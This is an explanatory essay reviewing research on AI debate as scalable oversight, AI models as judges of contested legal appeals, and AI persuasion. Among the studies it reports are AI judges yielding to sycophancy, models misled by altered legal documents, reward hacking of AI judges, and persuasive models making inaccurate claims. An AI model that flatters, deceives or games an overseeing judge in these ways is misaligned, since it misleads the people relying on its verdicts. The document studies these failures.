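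According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this protocol lets honest debaters win with computing resources comparable to their opponents', under certain stability assumptions. Stability means, roughly, that small changes in the estimates don't greatly change the conclusion. The hundred-step forecast would probably be unstable, since adding one percentage point of doubt to each step changes the outcome from certain to unlikely.

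The requirement that the two sides have "comparable" computing power is also a problem for B. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors, so A's fourfold budget might well count as comparable. But then the theorem doesn't predict how a fourfold budget would affect a particular dispute. If A's advantage is much larger, the guarantee no longer applies. Doubly-efficient debate tolerates a dishonest side with far more computing power, but only on questions where the honest side has enough to do the whole computation.

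### Experiments with evenly matched debaters

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a short story from a reading test called QuALITY, but the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that judges did better with skilled human debaters than with the AI debaters of the time. Michael and colleagues warned that their judges' high accuracy might be partly due to mistakes by the dishonest debaters, who may have missed good strategies or given up too easily.

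AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters a tool that marked genuine quotations from the story. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. But much of the gain seems to come from giving judges text they could not otherwise see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges already had all the material, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering alone. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates against themselves, which improved judges' accuracy by about 4%.

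Later experimenters have studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. For comparison, the same judge also hears the proposer alone, which researchers call consultancy. The score averages how well the judge does on right solutions and on wrong ones.

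| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
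| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It made no significant difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at this and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. The last column of the table, which covers only the judge's correct verdicts, shows that gpt-oss-20B did much less checking when it had a critic.

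Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they have only five pairings and the successful ones also used the more capable models. The figure in the first row also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions and falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In the experiment's successful pairings, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. This suggests that the quality of the ruling depends on the quality of the objection. If B's advocate is no better than the adjudicator at finding flaws in A's case, B may gain little by sending one. But the critic in this experiment was free to agree with the proposer, which made its disagreement informative. B's advocate will always disagree with A, so the adjudicator would learn less from the fact that it objects.

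Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and kept only the opening statements, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. That would help a community that can produce only one good reply.

Kenton and colleagues got a different result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI judge's verdicts served as rewards for training another model. With a deliberately weakened judge, an answer with a critique worked better than an answer alone, and adding a rebuttal worked better still. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge did nearly as well as a normal judge that heard only the answer and the critique. Perhaps a rebuttal rarely changes any one verdict but matters more when a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. A community that appears before the adjudicator every week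 is closer to the model's position than to that of a party in a single dispute.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

An adjudicator may lean towards one side before it hears the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a mistaken judge. For each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of their human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

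People chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single AI adviser, which argued for the truth in some sessions and for the falsehood in others. Debate helped, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start lower, which left it more room to improve.

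In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the judges were not instructed to hold any belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed judges to hold a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

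The planted beliefs weaken the design because an AI judge that keeps a false belief after a good argument may be following its instructions rather than being unresponsive to the argument. The results without planted beliefs are therefore better evidence about an adjudicator, and they differ a lot from model to model.

Carro and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people often already have strong views. Rahman and colleagues compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who held sceptical ones. Debate again worked better than a single adviser, but it helped the mainstream judges more than the sceptics, who had more to correct. Rahman's participants each judged several debates, so one debate could have influenced the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each person only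 one.

### When one debater is better than the other

In almost all of these experiments, the two AI debaters were copies of one model. The experimenters were testing whether debate helps a weak judge, not whether a strong liar beats a weak truth-teller, which is what B needs to know.

Experiments that make both debaters stronger at once do not answer B's question either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested debaters and judges of many different strengths. Stronger judges made better decisions, but stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters oppose each other, so when both improve, the truth-teller gets better at exposing lies as the liar gets better at telling them.

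Khan and colleagues came closer to B's question with a tournament. They made twenty debaters from four AI models, mostly by varying how many drafts each could write before submitting the most persuasive one. This is much like a rich community running many copies of its advocate. Each debater met four different opponents on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Every pair debated each question twice, switching sides for the second debate.

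Khan and colleagues used the results to calculate two ratings for each debater on the Elo scale used in chess, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher wins 76%. Elo is another form of contest formula, in which the chance that a strong liar beats a weak truth-teller depends on the gap between the liar's rating for wrong answers and the truth-teller's rating for right ones.

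Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The judge was therefore more accurate with two strong debaters than with two weak ones. But the tournament paired debaters of similar rank, so few contests were very unequal. Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy separately, in debates between copies of the same debater.

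Their experiments with a single adviser show what happens when one side has no advocate. They had the adviser argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. As the adviser became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the extra skill helped the adviser more when it was arguing for the wrong answer. When both sides had more persuasive advocates, the judge became more accurate. Between these two cases there must be a gap in skill beyond which a stronger advocate for A makes the judge less accurate, but the experiments do not show where it is.

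Even when the debaters were evenly matched, human judges sometimes chose the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues read those debates and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually a poor choice of quotations.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They gave each pair expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. Each model then argued sincerely for its own answer for five turns before a much weaker judge.

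The better model in each pair was right in about 65% of these disputes, so the judge would have been right about 65% of the time if that model had always won. The judge was actually right 49% of the time, about the same as a coin toss between the two answers. On the hardest set of questions, one judge was right only about a third of the time.

The stronger model did not always win, but the correct answer won no more often than it would by chance. The averages combine debates in which the weaker model was right with those in which it was wrong, so several patterns would fit them. The stronger model may have won half its debates regardless of which model was right. Or it may have won 65% of the debates in which it was right and 80% of those in which it was wrong, which would be very bad for B. Both patterns produce an accuracy of about 49%.

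Jiang and colleagues also told the models to look for the truth together and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose to 62%, still slightly below what the judge would have achieved by always trusting the better model. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4. In 36% of its moves, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer. If A and B sent advocates to reach an agreement like this, the side whose advocate switched less readily would have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case.

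Even two copies of one model may not be equal advocates. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues recorded which position each model preferred on subjective questions, then had the models debate them. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second.

AI companies train their models to be truthful, so a model that has to defend a false answer may argue badly or even concede. This probably makes debate look better in experiments with known answers. If the liar always conceded, the judge would be right every time, but we wouldn't learn whether debate can defeat a determined liar. Khan and colleagues saw models argue badly or concede on several sets of questions, and chose QuALITY partly because this was rarer there.

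In the dispute over the education charge, the same tendency might not favour the better case. If A and B use the same model, and it is biased towards the view that people should pay their debts, it may argue A's side better than B's. Swapping the advocates would not reveal this, because they are identical.

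## Experiments with unequal AI advocates on contested legal cases

Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, tested AI judges on questions with no agreed answer, like the one about the education charge. They used real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, and advocates of deliberately unequal quality.

### Fifteen split decisions

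Five of the fifteen appeals come from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Supreme Court of Ireland. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two paragraphs of argument, one for each side.

Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis wanted the advocates to vary in ability, and GPT-4o was older than the other three. For each side of each case, each advocate wrote five arguments from the facts alone and five more after also reading the arguments made in the real case. The arguments could be up to 300 words and had to be honest and faithful to the facts. This produced 300 arguments per advocate, or 1,200 in all.

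An AI judge then read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side. The two arguments always came from different advocates and appeared in random order. The judge reasoned step by step and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, which included large and small models and, in many cases, the same model with more or less reasoning. Every judge received the same prompts, and the experiment had 24,000 trials in total.

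Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so one could get the better case more often than its opponents only by luck. If the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time. Random assignment balances the strength of the sides on average, while having the advocates swap sides balances it within each case.

### The persuadability score

Suppose two advocates meet n times before the same judge, and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials. The judge's pairwise persuadability is

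p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If two advocates meet 100 times and the stronger one wins 75, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that each won half the trials, and 0.5 means that one won every time. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate. A judge's overall score is the average across all six pairings of the four advocates.

The score depends on the advocates as well as the judge, since even a gullible judge will score low if the advocates are equally good. The score cannot be negative, so luck alone pushes it above zero. With roughly 100 trials per pairing, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, which looks like a 54% win rate for a "stronger" advocate. The lowest overall score in the experiment was 0.08, about twice that. Suttle and Lillis also found that the win rates were statistically significant for all 20 judges.

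### How often the stronger advocate won

The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, although the highest overall score, 0.2008, implies 70% rather than 71%. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the stronger advocate won 67% of the most unequal trials. Under the contest model, if the cases were evenly balanced, that advocate multiplied its side's odds by about two. The same advantage would raise A's chance in the dispute over the education charge from 40% to about 58%, making A the favorite even though B has the better case. With DeepSeek's chat model as the judge, the stronger advocate won 90%, which would raise A's chance to about 85%.

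The judges probably did not see the cases as evenly balanced, so these figures may be too low for a close dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases when the advocates had worked from the facts alone. An average can hide a large effect in some cases. If advocates made no difference in half the cases, an overall win rate of 65% would mean that the stronger advocate won 80% of the others.

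These results do not give us the decisiveness of effort, because the advocates were different models and not one model with different budgets.

### Independent judgment or confusion

A judge may score low because it weighs both arguments and then decides for itself, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses almost at random. Each advocate wins about half the time in both cases, so a low score is not always a good sign.

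Suttle and Lillis separated the two with one-sided trials. The judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it afresh after reading one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. A judge with a considered view should usually keep it, while a judge that cannot evaluate arguments will tend to accept the only one it reads. In another version, the judge could also see its earlier answer. The table shows some of the results, along with the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties.

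| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pairing | Switched after a one-sided argument | Switched when also shown its earlier answer | Changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| DeepSeek chat | 90% | 76% | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral Small | 72% | 75% | 90% | 35% |
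| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 77% | 58% |

*This is Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns, because Google had withdrawn the earlier version. The first three rows show results at the higher of two reasoning settings, and the win rates are for arguments written from the facts alone.

GPT-5-nano's score in the first column is the lowest, but this probably reflects confusion rather than independence, since it switched sides in 82% of the one-sided trials. Mistral Small and GPT-5.1 have the same win rate in that column, yet Mistral Small switched sides more than four times as often when it heard a one-sided argument. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the larger closed models mostly form their own views, and that some small models are unsuitable as judges.

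The results for GPT-5.1 as a judge are still puzzling. In the two-sided trials, the stronger advocate won 72% of the time. It must have argued for the side the judge already preferred in about half of those trials. Even if it won all of these, it must also have won at least about 44% of the other trials, where it argued against the judge's preference. Yet when it argued against that preference unopposed, it succeeded only 17% of the time.

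A strong argument therefore seems to work better against a weak reply than against no reply. Perhaps a judge that receives only one side's argument allows for what the other side might have said, but stops doing so once it receives a poor reply. If so, B could be better off with no advocate than with a bad one. However, the one-sided trials used separate prompts, so this would need a direct test.

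The Claude models have a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of trials when it read only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Sycophancy matters less when both parties argue, since there is no single user to please. But it could be a problem if, as Demougin and Fluet suggest, the judge announces during the hearing how it will rule if no more evidence comes in, because the side about to lose would then be replying to the judge's own answer.

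### The order of the parties

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, and five of those seven favoured the party that came second.

Some of these changes are unrelated to order, because AI judges sometimes contradict themselves even when given identical input. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 split US appeals to three models 20 times each, with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed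 in how much weight they gave to the arguments or interests.

Suttle and Lillis measured how consistent their judges were without any arguments, and concluded that reversing the order adds considerable instability. This is true of some judges but not clearly of all. Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). It changed its answer in 11% of cases after a reversal, which may be ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in at most 6% of cases. It changed its answer in 18% of cases after a reversal, and most of those changes probably come from the order.

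More capable judges are less affected by the order of the answers on other tasks too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI judges on a standard test of choosing the better of two answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12% to 15% for the larger MiniMax models. An order effect that favours whoever comes second gives the richer community no particular advantage unless it can choose when to speak.

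### What persuaded the judges

An advocate can win by raising a point the judge would have missed, or by making a familiar point more persuasively. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to find out which of these mattered.

If GPT-4o loses because it misses good points, showing it the arguments from the real case should help it catch up. When advocates could read those arguments, overall persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. The researchers then had GPT-4o argue against itself before four judges, with only one copy seeing the arguments from the real case, and did the same with GPT-5.1. The copy that saw them won more often in all eight trials, with win rates from 51% to 68%.

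Eight out of eight would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the trials were independent. They may not have been, because each advocate argued before four judges, who may have read the same arguments. GPT-4o seemed to gain more from the help than GPT-5.1, which suggests part of GPT-4o's weakness was a lack of good points. For B, this means a list of the best available arguments would help a weak advocate but probably wouldn't bring it level with a strong one.

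Suttle and Lillis also compared the three legal systems, assuming that AI models have the best grasp of US law and the weakest grasp of Irish law. They reasoned that if legal content matters, an AI judge should be more persuadable where it has a better grasp of the law and can recognize a good point. As expected, judges were less persuadable on the Irish cases than on the US ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the differences between countries were significant in only 13 of the 40, and with five cases per country, one or two unusual cases could account for them.

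Two law graduates only partly agreed with the AI judges about which arguments were persuasive. Each graduate read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than if both had guessed. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The AI judges may therefore be responding to features that lawyers don't value. This is hard to establish because the graduates disagreed with each other so often, and experienced judges might have chosen differently from both.

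The number of arguments mattered a little, but in different directions for different judges. Gemini 3 Pro ruled for the advocate who made more arguments only 43% to 45% of the time, whereas the Qwen models did so 55% to 59% of the time. The argument counts are rough. Two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 texts and reached the same number for only one text, so Suttle and Lillis used an AI model to count them in the full set.

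They also sorted arguments by type. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. In the dispute over the charge, A might argue that "obstruct" means to block and that a bill doesn't block anyone. B might reply that the rule exists so that people can leave in practice. If the adjudicator prefers textual arguments, B is at a disadvantage. But advocates may turn to purpose because the text is against them, in which case their weak position, rather than their choice of argument, could explain the worse results.

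Opening with a precedent was associated with winning before most judges, but with losing before Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. A community that can practise on a copy of the adjudicator could learn such preferences and write to suit them, which would improve its chances even if its case were no stronger.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment covers only part of what A can do with its money. Both advocates worked from the same summary of the facts, so neither could win by finding better evidence. Each wrote one short argument, with no reply to the other side. A longer hearing might have increased the stronger advocate's advantage, or it might have let the weaker one recover in its reply.

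The newest judges and advocates in these experiments date from late 2025, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Stronger judges may be harder to sway, as the one-sided trials suggest, but communities can also use stronger advocates. Nobody knows whether the gap between two communities' future advocates will be larger or smaller than the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. *LegalWorld* (2026) tested models as lawyers in simulated litigation and found that they fell furthest short in courtroom advocacy, where weaker models had the larger shortfall. GPT-5.2 was best at arguing from evidence, and Kimi K2.5 was best at drafting.

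Some of the apparent persuadability could be favouritism. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models and found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis used OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models as both advocates and judges, so this bias may have affected some of their results. It can't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much better than GPT-4o, because OpenAI made both. But A could gain a few percentage points by hiring an advocate from the adjudicator's own family.

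Suttle and Lillis had no human judges to compare with the AI ones. In *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's *Gazette*, Suttle (2026) says that finding out whether AI judges are more persuadable than human judges would mean experimenting on human judges. If human judges favour the better advocate as often as AI judges do, AI adjudication would reproduce an old inequality without making it worse.

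They also did not measure whether better advocacy led to better rulings. Researchers can check this when they know the correct answers. For example, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) found in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* that adding an AI judge to a debate made answers about contracts more accurate. For contested cases, the nearest thing to a measure of quality is agreement with the real court.

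*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in simulated Chinese civil trials. On a subset of 30 cases, the rulings scored 5.47 for similarity to the real judgments. The score rose to 5.82 when the researchers strengthened the plaintiff and fell to 4.91 when they strengthened the defendant. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge identify the claims and who might be liable. If so, better advocacy for B, which brings the complaint, would improve the ruling, and better advocacy for A would harm it. But the pattern might only mean that plaintiffs had won most of the real cases.

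### Sympathy, wording and point of view

Some kinds of framing work less well on AI judges than on people. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy swayed the federal judges. GPT-4o still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant even when Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

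*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors in controversial criminal cases. An emotional statement from the defendant sometimes made the verdict harsher, apparently because the models treated it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency.

A judge that decides by precedent rather than sympathy may still favour A. B can easily find moving stories among A's former members, but precedents are more likely to favour a large community that has been before the adjudicator many times.

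An AI judge's verdict can depend on who tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on moral conflicts, changing how each conflict was told but not the conflict itself. Superficial changes had little effect on the verdicts, but changes in the narrator's point of view often shifted them. The verdicts shifted most with how the researchers asked for them, such as whether the model had to choose from fixed labels or could answer freely. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than humans, which is the tendency to see someone as more moral for having been wronged.

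These results seem to conflict with the finding that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. A likely explanation is that models set aside non-legal considerations when told to apply the law, but not when asked for a moral verdict. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir (2026) found a similar pattern in about 50,000 decisions by three AI models, laypeople and legal professionals. The humans balanced legal rules against justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

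Whoever writes the adjudicator's instructions may therefore influence its rulings more than either advocate. The instructions "Follow the shared rules as written" and "decide fairly between the communities" could lead to opposite rulings on the education charge. If the instructions leave open which standard applies, A and B will argue about that first, and the better advocate may win.

The same models varied much less from one decision to the next than the humans did. This is compatible with the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, because they tested older models on appeals that had split the judges. An adjudicator could be very consistent on ordinary disputes and still give unstable answers to hard questions.

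*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that AI models' interpretations of legal language were also unstable, and often differed from human judgments. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked AI models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". An adjudicator might ask the same about "obstruct", and A and B would each try to control how it phrased the question.

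### Cited authority

Citing a source can also persuade a judge, and it works on AI models even when the source is false or altered. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. Models answered from memory, then with the correct legal documents, then with altered ones. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relations between laws to suggest a wrong answer without stating it.

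| Model | From memory | With correct documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the altered documents led the two stronger models to the wrong answer far more often than chance. The models that used correct documents best were also among the easiest to mislead. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 88% with correct documents to about 36% when only a fifth of the material was altered.

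This experiment did not involve judging disputes, and it is a little unfair as a test of the models. The prompt allowed them to discount misleading material, but a lawyer would normally also rely on what looks like the official text of a law. There was also no opposing party to object, whereas in a real dispute B could point out that A had misquoted the rule, if B had the means to check. A would lose its advantage if the adjudicator fetched the text itself.

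Ordinary citations also sway models. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) varied whether a claim was true and whether its citation was real. Adding a citation, real or invented, increased errors in every model tested, and the effect was largest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. That could hurt an honest party whose advocate gets a reference wrong.

The speaker's status can also affect the judgment. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested endorsements at four levels of expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions, and found that models deferred more to people with higher stated expertise. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as an expert's to the same answers labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers of unknown origin last. A can afford eminent experts, so these effects would help A even if the experts added nothing to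 its argument. The adjudicator could avoid some of this by reading submissions without the names.

### Where AI already helps to decide cases

Arbitration has gone furthest in using AI to decide disputes. According to Suttle, the American Arbitration Association launched a service in 2026 in which AI leads the decision and a human reviews and validates its output. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner expects AI to catch on in private adjudication before it does in the courts, because it is faster and much cheaper. Courts in Quebec have already annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI.

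Courts mostly use AI to assist human judges. Suttle cites Northwestern University research that found 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work. IBM is working with German regional courts on systems for managing cases and drafting judgments, and the British government plans AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Courts. Guidelines for Irish judges caution against relying on AI for legal analysis, and the EU's AI Act classes AI used in the justice system as high-risk.

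Advocates also use AI, sometimes badly. Suttle mentions a database of 1,598 cases involving sources invented by AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that such errors have also appeared in judges' orders, and that California requires its courts to adopt AI-use policies that address them.

Used well, AI may already match good human advocates. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. As Ho and Martin recount in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

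## Experiments on AI persuasion and bargaining

A and B may never ask the adjudicator about the education charge. Their advocates could agree on a lower charge, or B's advocate could try to persuade A's members to abolish it. Researchers have tested AI systems as persuaders and bargainers in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Some varied a model's size, training and instructions separately, which helps explain why one AI advocate is stronger than another. Others asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed being at a disadvantage.

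### What makes an AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

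Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. The training developers do afterwards could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger.

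Instructions also affected persuasiveness. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Personal details about the listener added less than a point.

The more persuasive models and instructions usually produced more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between set-ups.

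Newer models are now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

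| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Much of its advantage seems to come from volume. This may also help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes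 much of the variation in their results to context.

Arguing without AI may put a community at a greater disadvantage than using a weaker model. Elite debaters trailed the AI by 4.6 points, while the two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, though these figures come from different experiments. A community that refuses to use AI, perhaps for religious reasons, could be worse off than one that can only afford a cheap model.

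Submitting more arguments may help less with an AI adjudicator, since Suttle and Lillis's judges did not consistently favour the side with more arguments. But the submissions in that study were at most about as long as one AI message in the 2026 persuasion experiments, so the study could not show what happens when one side submits thirty-seven claims and the other twelve.

### Buying the advantage

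A community can buy some of this persuasiveness. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI that predicts which reply will most change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models.

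A poor community could therefore catch up for little money if someone shared a reward model with it. Collecting the conversations costs the most, and it favours a large community with a long record of disputes. A community that can practise on a copy of the adjudicator needs computing power but no such record.

Equal access to AI might not remove one side's advantage. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides can use the best systems, the companies that supply those systems gain leverage, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If A and B share a model that argues A's side better than B's, the developer may have chosen that bias deliberately.

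### More claims, less truth

The AI's claims tended to be somewhat less accurate when it was more persuasive. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to focus on information. In the set-ups the researchers identified as most persuasive, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

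A large Llama model told to use fabricated information became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may just be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

However, listeners did little to punish false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An advocate who checks every claim, and so makes fewer of them, may be at a disadvantage against one who doesn't. Nobody in these conversations was there to contradict the AI. B's advocate could do that, but would usually need more time to check a claim than the other side needed to make it.

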